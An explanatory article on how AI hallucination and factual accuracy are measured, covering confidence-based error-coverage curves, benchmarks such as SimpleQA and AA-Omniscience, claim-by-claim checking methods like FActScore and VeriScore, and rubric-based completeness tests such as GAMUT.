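A single score describes a model at one level of caution. To measure other levels, the tester can have the model answer every question and state how likely each answer is to be right. The tester then accepts only the most confident answers and calculates what share of them are wrong. Repeating this with more and more answers accepted gives a curve of error rate against coverage.

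Suppose a model answers ten questions. Ranked from most to least confident, its answers are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong.

| Answers accepted | Coverage | Error rate among accepted answers | Score at t = 0 | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 30% | 0% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Top 6 | 60% | 17% | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Top 8 | 80% | 25% | 6 | 4 | 0 |
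| All 10 | 100% | 40% | 6 | 2 | −6 |

At a threshold of 0.75, this model scores best by giving only its three most confident answers, and at 0.5 by giving its top six or eight. The average error rate can be misleading here. The top eight answers have an error rate of only 25%, but the last two of the ten are both wrong, so accepting them lowers the score.

If a model's confidence were unrelated to whether its answers were right, its curve would be roughly flat, because dropping the least confident answers would remove right and wrong ones at the same rate. If confidence is informative, the curve starts low and rises. Two models' curves can cross, so that one model is more reliable when it answers half the questions and the other when it answers nearly all of them. The left end of any curve is noisy because it depends on few answers.

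The curve depends only on the order of the confidence values. A model that assigns 99% confidence to its better answers and 90% to its worse ones has the same curve as one that assigns 60% and 30%, so a good curve doesn't mean a model is well calibrated.

The published SimpleQA results give only one point on each model's curve. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48% of the questions, 54% of its answers were wrong. When o4-mini answered 99%, 76% were wrong, but it might have done as well as gpt-5-thinking-mini if it had withheld its least confident answers. Answering only the 48% of questions it was most confident about would have given o4-mini an error rate of 50% if those included every question it got right, or 76% if its confidence was unrelated to correctness. The 54% for gpt-5-thinking-mini is close to the best o4-mini could have achieved, so gpt-5-thinking-mini is probably better at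 judging its own answers.

### SimpleQA and FACTS

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024. People wrote its questions, and each was meant to have one answer that wouldn't change over time. A second person answered each question independently as a check. The writers looked for questions that the models of the time got wrong, which is one reason the scores are low.

Google DeepMind later released SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions taken from the original. The company removed near-duplicates and questions with unreliable answers, and balanced the topics. The smaller set takes less compute to run and should contain fewer mistakes, but its scores have a wider margin of error.

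Both tests summarize results with an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions that the model gets right and the share of its answers that are right. The harmonic mean is a kind of average that stays close to the lower of two numbers. The F-score is 24% for o4-mini and 30% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, the more cautious model. But it discourages guessing only weakly, because one more answer raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. At 30%, gpt-5-thinking-mini would gain by answering whenever its confidence is above 15%.

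According to OpenAI's post, some models get nearly 100% on SimpleQA. They presumably searched the web, in which case their scores measure search as much as knowledge. A SimpleQA score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether the model could search.

Google's FACTS leaderboard averages scores from several tests, which cover questions a model answers from memory, questions for which it can search, questions about images, and answers based on a supplied document. The relevant score for short-answer accuracy is therefore the one for answers from memory, not the average.

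Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* highlights the leaderboard's "hedging rate", which measures how often a model avoids committing to an answer. Accuracy on the image questions was below 50%. The article also suggests caution because the test treats Wikipedia as the source of truth for answers from memory, and because a Google model led Google's own leaderboard. Neither fact makes the results wrong, but a test by an outside organisation would be more convincing.

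### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience is such a test, and models answer its questions without search or other tools. Its main score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so it ranges from −100 to 100. Each wrong answer therefore carries a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5.

Scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a new high of 13 soon afterwards. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. The company then replaced the questions with a new set of 3,000, called v1.1, so later scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. On 1 November 2026,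 Gemini 4 Carbon led v1.1 with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46). Artificial Analysis has since covered newer models, including Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the order may have changed.

The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because it leaves out correct answers. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered only partly, or declined. On SimpleQA, where OpenAI counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, this definition would raise gpt-5-thinking-mini's rate from 26% to 33% (26 out of 78) and o4-mini's from 75% to 99%.

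This definition is useful because it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, but the rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40, for a rate of 10/50, or 20%. If a new version answers 20 of the declined questions correctly and changes nothing else, its rate rises to 10/30, or 33%.

A very low rate can also come from declining almost everything. The lowest rate on the original version in September 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a small model that can probably answer few of the questions correctly. On v1.1 the lowest was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Argon wasn't among the top three on net score, so it must have got fewer than half of the questions right.

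The published figures are enough to calculate the share of all questions that a model got wrong. Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Carbon's wrong answers were 11% of everything it didn't get right, and its right answers exceeded its wrong ones by 54 percentage points, so it got about 59% right and a little under 5% wrong. The table compares the two models, with all figures approximate.

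| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 4.6% | 22% |
| Withheld or partial | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Score at t = 0 | 59 | 68 |
| Score at t = 0.5 | 54 | 46 |
| Score at t = 0.75 | 45 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but it seldom declines the ones it can't answer correctly. It is the better model for someone who wants an answer even when the chance of it being right is low. Carbon is better for someone whose minimum acceptable chance is above roughly 35%. Fable 5.1 is right about two-thirds of the time, so the 69% is not the share of all questions it gets wrong.

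News reports make this kind of mistake. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, writes that Grok hallucinated on about 22% of all questions. This appears to be the same result reported in The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*, which correctly explains that Grok 4.20 gave a wrong answer about one time in five when it didn't have the right one.

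The 4.2% that Voss gives for Gemini 4 Carbon is also doubtful. He attributes it to an update of AA-Omniscience v1.1 on 7 November 2026, but Artificial Analysis listed Carbon at 11% six days earlier. A new measurement could have changed the figure, though such a large fall on the same test would be surprising. Most likely, the 4.2% belongs to Gemini 4 Argon, whose rate rounds to 4%. It could instead be Carbon's wrong answers as a share of all questions, but that share should be between about 4.3% and 4.8%, allowing for rounding in the published figures. The safer figure for Carbon is 11%.

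Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) makes a related error. Its headline calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, based on Carbon's net score of 54. That score is the highest, but it also rewards knowledge, and Argon has a lower hallucination rate.

### Whether mainstream tests now penalise errors

Some evaluations penalize hallucinations, but right-or-wrong grading is still common. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely reported ranking of models, combines nine tests. In its current version, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and avoiding hallucinations on that test counts for 5%. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave these weights as 8% and 4% in June, so the hallucination penalty has grown slightly but still has half the weight given to accuracy.

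These weights discourage guessing. For a model with Carbon's results, an extra answer raises the index only if it is more than about 58% likely to be right. The index is also affected by an odd feature of the hallucination rate, which rises when a model replaces an abstention with a correct answer. For Fable 5.1, that rise would roughly cancel the gain in accuracy.

Four other tests, which together make up 45% of the index, give zero for both a failed attempt and no attempt. One of them is HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, which was among the nine right-or-wrong benchmarks in OpenAI's preprint. Under its instructions, the model states its confidence in each answer, which provides the information needed for an error-coverage curve, but the index uses only the share of correct answers. Artificial Analysis's published scoring rules for the nine tests in the index include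 no stated confidence threshold of the kind OpenAI proposed.

The company's version of a legal test from Harvey, which is not part of the index, gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. But the test still scores a wrong document no lower than a missing one, even though the wrong document would be worse for a lawyer about to file it in court.

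## Checking long answers claim by claim

A tester can compare a short answer such as "six tablets" with a stored answer, but a biography has no single correct version. Testers therefore usually look for evidence on each atomic claim. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, call this the dominant method but criticise its reliance on noisy web search.

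### The procedure

1. Split the answer into atomic claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
3. Drop anything that nobody could check, such as opinions, advice and fiction.
4. Search for evidence on each remaining claim, either on the web or in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia.
5. Have a person or a model judge label each claim as supported, contradicted or not supported by that evidence.
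6. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of claims checked. The result is the answer's factual precision.

Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. She died in 1936. She never liked beetroot soup." Suppose also that the search finds nothing about the soup.

| Claim after rewriting | Label |
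|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867 | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911 | Supported |
| Marie Curie died in 1936 | Contradicted (she died in 1934) |
| Marie Curie never liked beetroot soup | Not supported |

The score depends on what the tester does with the last claim.

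| Treatment of the soup claim | Score |
|---|---|
| Count it as an error | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Leave it out | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Count only contradicted claims as errors | 5 of 6 (83%) |

Step 3 keeps the soup claim because it is a factual statement that might be checked against a letter or memoir, unlike "Curie was an inspiration to us all". The main tests count such a claim as an error if testers find no evidence for it. This may be unfair, since the claim could be true, but leaving out every claim without evidence would probably be worse, because a model could then fill its answers with obscure inventions without lowering its score.

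### From FActScore to VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues developed the procedure for biographies in *FActScore* (2023). They asked three systems to write biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages, and paid freelancers to check each claim against English Wikipedia. The share of claims that Wikipedia supported was 42.5% for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, 58.3% for ChatGPT, and 71.5% for Perplexity, which searches the web. ChatGPT's share fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems also made more errors towards the end of a biography, which a test of short answers would not show.

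FActScore assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025) keeps these assumptions. They are fairly safe for biographies checked against Wikipedia, but less so for medical advice such as the warfarin example.

The freelancers could also mark a claim as irrelevant. The published figures imply that these claims stayed in the total and so lowered the score. Leaving them out would raise ChatGPT's score to about 65% and Perplexity's to about 85%. Perplexity would gain 14 points, slightly more than the original gap between the two systems.

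SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, extended the method beyond biographies. According to *HalluLens* (2025), it uses Google Search instead of a fixed source, with GPT-3.5 as its language model. It also adds steps that rewrite vague claims and remove irrelevant ones. Wei and colleagues released it with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that SAFE still extracted statements that nobody could check, such as "I am 1000% better." Their method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that describe an event or a state in the real world. The extractor receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can usually replace pronouns without a separate rewriting step. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query and gives the judge up to ten results.

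Three raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. This probably overstates VeriScore's advantage, because Song and colleagues asked the raters to favour lists with little uncheckable content but, to save time and money, had left out SAFE's step for removing irrelevant claims.

Several later projects, including *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), use VeriScore nearly unchanged. Others change one step. In *FIRE* (2024), the judge can trigger another search before giving a verdict. *VeriFact* (2025) stores the web pages it used, so researchers can repeat a test after the web has changed.

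Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore to test models on six sets of prompts. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7% precision, while the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 averaged 55.0%. QwQ, another reasoning model, scored 13 points lower than Qwen 2.5. All four models are now old, but the gaps are consistent with Olmo 3's lower score on factual questions.

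### Why "not supported" does not mean false

A claim can lack support because it is false, because nobody has written about it online, or because the search missed the right page. Song and colleagues had annotators label 320 claims from several kinds of answer, using VeriScore's search results. The annotators judged 55% of the claims to be supported and 42% inconclusive. The search results contradicted nine claims, or about 3%. VeriScore labels both inconclusive and contradicted claims "unsupported", so in this sample 94% of the claims labeled unsupported would be inconclusive.

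Contradictions are more common in biographies, where many claims are dates, titles and names. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims in detail:

- Wikipedia directly contradicted 13. For example, Perplexity named the baseball player Eric Hacker Pitcher of the Year when he had been Pitcher of the Week.
- Seven were missing from the relevant page.
- Five were subjective.
- Three had the wrong label because of an annotator's mistake.
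- One was irrelevant, and one came from an error in Wikipedia itself.

Min and colleagues treat the seven missing claims as errors because Wikipedia should mention them if they are true. That is reasonable for the claim that Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra*, which neither her page nor the film's page mentions. It is less convincing for the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan has given money to charity, since an encyclopedia could easily leave that out.

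The label "unsupported" also changes meaning between papers. The checker in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses "Not Supported" for details that appear to be fabricated or incorrect, and "Insufficient Information" for those it can't verify. A 40% unsupported rate from this checker would therefore be much worse than a 40% rate from VeriScore.

Treating every unsupported claim as false can be very misleading, as the lowest published scores show. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) measured the precision of six models on the 183 FActScore biographies and found scores from 6.3% for Qwen2.5-7B to 14.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These are small or inexpensive models, but it is hard to believe that around nine in ten of their statements were false. Unsupported claims were the largest class for every model and every set of prompts,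 and they far outnumbered contradicted ones.

A comparison with *Learning to Reason for Factuality* suggests that much of the problem comes from how the answers were checked. Both papers tested Llama-3.1-8B with prompts about the same 183 people. The model scored 8.0% in the first paper and 25.9% in the second, which used VeriScore. On LongFact, it scored 36% and 60%, though the two papers sampled different prompts.

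The gap most likely comes from how the two papers searched for evidence. VeriScore searches separately for each claim, whereas Jafari and colleagues fetched one set of documents for each prompt and checked every claim against it. Those documents yielded about 11 distinct facts per person, while Llama-3.1-8B made about 36 claims. The documents may contain more than the extracted facts, but a true claim about someone's later career would still fail the check if the fetched passages covered only their youth. The two papers also used different judges, which may account for some of the gap.

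Jafari and colleagues report supported, unsupported and contradicted claims separately, which is better practice than giving precision alone. They also measure missing facts, which the next section covers. A tester who needs to estimate the actual error rate can have a person research a random sample of the unsupported claims. Suppose 5% of a model's claims are contradicted and 40% are unsupported, and the researcher finds that a quarter of the sampled unsupported claims are false. The estimated error rate is then 5% plus 10%, or 15%, whereas the precision score of 55% would have suggested an error rate of 45%.

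### Errors in splitting and rewriting

If a system splits an answer too finely, trivial truths raise the score. SAFE turned one statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". In another case it extracted "3.2 is a number". If a splitter added "Marie Curie was a person", "Warsaw is a city" and "1867 is a year" to the earlier example, precision would rise from 67% to 78% (7 of 9) without any change to the biography. Splitting one false statement into several false claims would also lower the score artificially.

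Some claims can't be split without losing their meaning. One model generated the claim that Chuck Norris's win at a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker could confirm both the win and the reputation without confirming that one led to the other. Such claims are common outside biographies. In samples of 200, Song and colleagues found an average of 7 words per claim in FActScore's biographies and 12 in answers to general questions. They expect long claims like these to be inconclusive more often.

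Claims can also lose context when a system extracts them from an answer. FActScore's splitter produced "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of Lanny Flaherty, and no search can establish who "His" refers to. *FactBench* (2024) therefore distinguishes statements that a checker can verify directly, such as the memory bandwidth of a named graphics card, from those that need additional information. VeriScore helps by looking at more of the text, but it cannot add information that the answer never gave. One of its claims mentioned "a systematic review" in a nicotine journal without saying which review.

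### Errors in the evidence

In the study of 320 claims, the top search result supported or contradicted the claim only 35.6% of the time, and the last result did so 13.3% of the time. VeriScore's judge receives only the title, link and short extract that Google returns for each page. These were not enough to settle a claim that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868, because no extract mentioned both the tigers and the period.

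Changing the source can also change the labels. *FactAlign* (2024) used SAFE's procedure with Wikipedia in place of Google. Its counts correlated with SAFE's original counts at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones, and the paper concludes that the change made very little difference. That may be right for ranking models, but the correlations don't show that the two checkers would give the same precision, because a correlation can be high even when one checker consistently finds less support than the other.

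Sources are sometimes wrong. Min and colleagues found one case in which Wikipedia's text credited the film *Kick* with several awards for its debut director, while a table on the site listed only one. Perplexity repeated the wrong version. This was one case in a sample of 30 unsupported claims (3.3%), which is far too small to estimate a rate. Because the sample included no supported claims, it also couldn't reveal false claims that passed because a page contained the same mistake.

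### Errors by the judge

Human annotators don't always agree about whether evidence supports a claim. In Song and colleagues' study, all three annotators gave the same label to 82% of the claims they all labeled. Pairs of FActScore annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the system. Model judges also make errors. The judge that Song and colleagues trained had an F-score of 0.84 against the human labels, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Those labels came from hired annotators, who may miss errors that a subject specialist would notice.

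A model judges claims much less accurately without documents to check them against. When ChatGPT judged InstructGPT's biographies from memory, it estimated their precision at 82%, nearly double the 42.5% that people had found. With passages from Wikipedia, its estimate fell to 47.6%, and most of its remaining mistakes were accepting unsupported claims.

Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2% for their automatic version. This is the gap between the automatic and human scores for a whole system, not the share of claims the judge gets wrong. It also depends on choosing the best judge for each system. The judge that came within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT was 9.9 points off for Perplexity. A judge that labelled claims at random would have been only 7.5 points off for InstructGPT, because that system's human score was near 50%.

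A judge's frequent errors on individual claims can cancel out in the average. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of unsupported claims and rejects 10% of supported ones. If 75% of a model's claims are supported, the judge's estimate will be exactly 75%. The estimate will be 87% for a model whose true precision is 95%, and 63% for one whose true precision is 55%, so a difference of 40 points shrinks to 24. The judge still ranks the models correctly, but its verdicts on single claims are unreliable, which matters if a developer uses them to correct an answer or as a training reward.

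### Better prompts: FACTORY

A low score can also come from a bad question. GPT-4 wrote the prompts in LongFact. One is about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed in 1494. Another is "Who is Emilia Chico?", although she is not a well-known figure. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *FACTORY* that 16% of FactBench's hard prompts contain words such as "best" and "top", which suggests that these prompts ask for opinions.

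FACTORY used language models to write questions based on Wikipedia titles, then kept those on which two Llama models scored below 60% precision. Next, 39 annotators checked that each question had a factual answer in public sources, made sense on its own and wouldn't go out of date. They edited or rejected about 20% of the questions, leaving 10,156, of which 421 form a "hard" set.

Chen, Li and colleagues then tested six leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave each retrieved passages to use. Human annotators checked 100 sentences per model for each set of prompts.

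| Prompts | Approximate precision, judged by people |
|---|---|
| LongFact | over 90% for most models |
| FactBench, hard set | 85% |
| FACTORY | 75% |
| FACTORY, hard set | 60% |

The paper's abstract describes the other 40% of claims on the hard set as "not factual", but its introduction explains that annotators found no support for them online. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* gives the models' precision on FACTORY as about 40%, which is actually the share of claims without support.

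Scores drop from 90% to 60% partly because the hard set's creators picked questions on which Claude and GPT models scored around 50%. They did much of the filtering with automatic checking, so the set may favour topics on which evidence is hard to find as well as those on which models are wrong. The set is useful for comparing models that all score above 90% on LongFact, but it is a poor guide to how often they err on ordinary questions.

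### What checking costs

Human checking is slow and expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to check each biography, and the biographies contained 26 to 41 claims on average. FACTORY's annotators needed about 12 minutes per sentence, so 100 sentences took around 20 hours for each model and set of prompts.

Checking 400 answers with VeriScore using OpenAI's models cost $1,038, or about $2.60 each, at 2024 prices. Those answers averaged 40 sentences, compared with 6 to 10 for the biographies, so the saving is much larger per sentence than per answer. SAFE's two extra steps took 35 minutes per 100 claims with GPT-4, and their instructions alone cost about $1.70.

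Song and colleagues also trained two small open models to do the splitting and judging, which avoids the fees for OpenAI's models. The original program takes about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to under five seconds, which is fast enough to score answers during training. They did this by processing the sentences and claims in parallel, but needed 32 high-end graphics processors.

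## Checking whether an answer is complete

Omissions are harder to check than false claims because there is no sentence to compare with the evidence. An ibuprofen schedule can be correct but lack a warning about warfarin, and a tester who has never heard of the interaction won't notice. Before anyone can measure factual recall, someone has to decide what the answer should contain, and reasonable people may disagree about that.

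Testers have measured an answer's completeness against a target number of facts, facts extracted from retrieved documents, questions drawn from a collection of texts, or lists written by experts.

### Counting facts up to a target

The method that takes the least work counts the facts in an answer without considering which facts they are. Jerry Wei and colleagues, who introduced SAFE, divide the number of supported claims by a target, K, and cap the result at 100%. According to Jafari and colleagues, K is the median number of claims that a group of models made in response to the prompt.

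If K is 4, answer B from the warfarin example has a recall of 100%, even though it gives four dosing facts, all correct, and no warning. An answer with four true statements about the history of ibuprofen gets the same score. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) adds that a suitable K is hard to choose and that the score doesn't identify the missing facts. A developer couldn't use it to discover that a model leaves out warnings. One advantage of the cap is that an answer gains nothing from extra length once it reaches the target.

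### Extracting facts from documents

Jafari and colleagues build a list of facts for each prompt:

1. Retrieve documents, from Wikipedia for biographies and from Google for LongFact.
2. Have a model list the facts in each passage, then merge duplicates.
3. Have a model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps to answer the question) and for salience (how central it is to the topic).
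4. Rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and add them to get the fact's weight.
5. Have a judge decide whether the answer states or clearly implies each fact.
6. Divide the weight of the covered facts by the weight of all the facts.

Suppose a model rates the six facts in the warfarin example as follows.

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen may increase the risk of bleeding with warfarin | 5 | 5 | 2 |
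| Each of the four dosing facts | 4 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Paracetamol is an alternative | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The weights add up to 8, and answer B covers 5 of that, so its weighted recall is 63%. Its unweighted recall was 67%, so the weights barely change the result even though the missing fact has the highest possible ratings. On a scale this narrow, one fact can't easily outweigh all the others combined.

Jafari and colleagues report their main results using plain recall, which counts every fact equally. They conclude in their abstract that models do much better on precision than on recall. That holds for biographies and for LongForm, a set of prompts that a model wrote from existing documents, but on LongFact three of the six models do better on recall. The last column below is calculated from the published ratio of claims to facts.

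| Model (LongFact prompts) | Precision | Recall | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.9% | 30.3% | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 34.4% | 31.8% | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5% | 34.7% | 39 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.5% | 37.9% | 34 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.6% | 42.6% | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.6% | 44.4% | 60 |

The biography results are hard to trust. Recall ranged from 3.0% to 10.9%, and there were about 11 facts per person, so even the best model covered only about one of them. Recall may be this low partly because the model in step 2 was told to list facts that reveal "something unusual about the topic" and to avoid general statements. Its lists probably contain details that a good short biography would leave out. Precision was probably underestimated too, so these data don't show whether errors or omissions are the bigger problem.

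Jafari and colleagues also varied how many of the top-rated facts they counted. Models covered the few most important facts better than they covered the full list. This finding seems more dependable because both sets of facts come from the same documents.

### Mining questions from a corpus

Dejl and colleagues also begin with a set of texts that they assume contains all the key information. In one of their methods, a model writes questions about the texts and the answer being tested, and drops those with little relevance to what the user asked. It then answers the remaining questions from each text and from the answer, and compares the results. If the texts include a warfarin leaflet, one question might be "What can happen if someone on warfarin takes ibuprofen?" The model can answer this from the leaflet but not from answer B, so the warning goes on the list of missing facts.

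They compared this with two other methods. One splits the answer and the texts into short statements and asks a model, pair by pair, whether one statement implies another. An answer with 20 statements and texts with 60 would need 5,940 judgements, each made without surrounding context. The other method gives a model the question, the texts and the answer in a single prompt and asks what the answer covers and what it misses.

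People checked 50 results from each method and judged 88% entirely correct for the single prompt, 66% for the questions and 48% for the pairs of statements. Even with margins of error of roughly 9 to 14 points, the single prompt did surprisingly well for such a simple method. It was less reliable on a second dataset with long texts, where the question method beat it with three of the five judge models and lost to it with one. In the cases Dejl and colleagues reviewed there, the single prompt sometimes failed to match statements of the same fact that were worded differently.

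The choice of method also changes the score. Dejl and colleagues gave five models 500 questions from a Reddit forum, with three web texts per question, and asked for comprehensive answers. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, covered 83% of the relevant facts when measured with the single prompt and 71% with the question method, probably because the question method picked out more details. A recall of 80% therefore means little unless the tester explains how the list of facts was made.

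### Lists written by experts

A specialist can decide what an answer needs to include without relying on a search. Chen and colleagues cite several tests that grade answers against criteria written by experts, including HealthBench (2025), which tests answers about health.

For the warfarin question, a pharmacist might write three criteria: the answer warns about bleeding, tells the person to speak to a doctor first, and mentions paracetamol. She might well leave out the dosing schedule, since this person shouldn't start ibuprofen without advice. Answer B would meet none of these criteria, although it had a recall of 67% against the list of six facts. An automatic method that extracts facts from pages about ibuprofen would probably include the dosing schedule.

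The drawback is the work involved. In the study by Wu and colleagues, specialists had to rate about 42 possible actions per case. Each new question needs a new list, so this method is better suited to a fixed test than to checking a chatbot's everyday answers to users.

A plain list also works badly when many different answers are equally good. If someone asks which traditional dishes use a certain ingredient, no particular dish is essential, but an answer that names only one is incomplete.

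### GAMUT's structured lists

Meta released GAMUT in August 2026 to deal with such cases. It contains 1,813 questions that a person wearing smart glasses might ask about something in view. For example, someone looking at a plate of jollof rice, a West African dish, might ask what it is, what goes into it and how to make it.

Chen and colleagues write the grading rubric in two stages. They first describe a good answer in a structured form that can express choices and sequences. They then use fixed rules to turn this description into separate checks, because model judges apply simple checks more consistently than a complicated description. The description can contain five types of item.

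| Type | Example | Checks it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Simple knowledge | The name of the dish | One |
| Strict list | Its core ingredients | One per ingredient |
| Flexible list | Dishes that use a given ingredient | One for naming enough of them, plus credit for naming more |
| Process | The steps in cooking it | One per step, plus one or two for the order |
| Relationship | Why a lead-based glaze runs when a potter fires it | One for the thing it relates to, plus one per aspect of the connection |

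A list or process can also imply a general point that no single item states. For instance, if several versions of a dish use different red meats, the general point is that the dish nearly always contains red meat.

Each item belongs to one of three tiers. Answer-Critical items must appear in a correct answer, Valuable items make it noticeably better, and Context items give helpful background. Checks for optional extras go one tier below the item they come from.

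Suppose there are seven acceptable dishes and the list is Answer-Critical. The rules produce one Answer-Critical check, "mention at least 2 of the following", with all seven named, and seven Valuable checks, one for each dish. An answer that names two of the dishes passes the Answer-Critical check and two Valuable checks, and one that names five passes three more Valuable checks. Naming a dish that isn't among the seven makes no difference. For lists of more than seven, a few checks with higher targets replace the checks for individual items, so that minor details don't dominate the rubric.

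A judge then marks each check as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. Giving a plant's genus but not its species, for example, partly meets a check for the species. The score for a tier is:

s = (M + 0.5P − 2C)/(M + P + S + 2C)

- M is the number of checks the answer meets.
- P is the number it partly meets.
- S is the number it misses.
- C is the number it contradicts.

In a tier with six checks, an answer that meets three and misses three scores 3/6, or 0.5. An answer that meets four and contradicts two scores (4 − 4)/(4 + 4), or 0, even though it contains more correct facts. An answer that contradicts all six scores −1.

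The penalty works much like a confidence threshold. If the first of these answers added a statement on one of the three missing points, its score would rise to 0.67 if the statement was right and fall to 0.14 if it contradicted the check. Adding the statement would therefore raise the expected score only if the statement was more than about 68% likely to be right.

The overall score gives the Answer-Critical tier a weight of 0.6, the Valuable tier 0.3 and the Context tier 0.1. If a question has no checks in one tier, the other tiers share its weight. Because the weights are fixed, many minor checks can't outweigh a few essential ones.

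### GAMUT's results

The table shows five of the 14 models that Chen and colleagues tested. The last three columns are for the version with images. In the text-only version, each question names its subject, so the model doesn't have to recognise anything in a photograph. Scores are on a scale from −100 to 100.

| Model | Score with images | Score in text only | Checks met | Missing | Contradicted |
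|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 73.7 | 55.2% | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 59.9 | 45.3% | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 | 58.5 | 39.5% | 42.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 56.5 | 29.7% | 54.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1 | 17.7 | 14.2% | 68.3% | 8.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on both versions, missed about seven times as many checks as it contradicted. All 14 models predate the leading models of autumn 2026, so current scores may well be higher.

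The 4.1% covers only conflicts with the rubric, not all of the model's errors. The judge doesn't penalize a false statement about something the rubric doesn't mention, such as an invented eighth traditional dish. GAMUT shows that models more often omit an expected fact than get it wrong, but it can't show how many other errors they make. To find those, a tester still needs to check the answer's claims one by one.

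Chen and colleagues describe having to recognise the image as lowering scores fairly uniformly, by roughly 10 to 20 points for nearly every model, but the exceptions are large enough to matter when choosing a model. Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 7 points in the text version and dropped from third place to fifth, while GPT-4o gained 22 and overtook Claude Sonnet 4.6. The text scores are therefore the better guide for someone building a text chatbot.

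They also report that 98% of the questions need more than isolated facts, and argue that a flat checklist would misrepresent those questions. The figure is this high partly because they selected questions that need answers of several paragraphs and instructed the model that drafted the rubrics to turn any incomplete set of facts into a full list or process. The share would probably be lower for ordinary questions to a chatbot.

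### Matching the list to the answer

Even with a good list, someone has to decide whether the answer contains each item. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) gives an example in which a list of European film directors includes Federico Fellini and Ingmar Bergman. The answer calls Fellini "Il Maestro" and mentions Bergman's son but not Bergman. A program that looks for matching names would miss Fellini and might wrongly give credit for Bergman.

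The method splits the answer into facts. For each item on the list, it picks out the few facts with the most similar wording and asks a model whether they imply the item. If they don't, it tries again with the facts closest in meaning. Checking only a few facts at a time keeps each prompt short.

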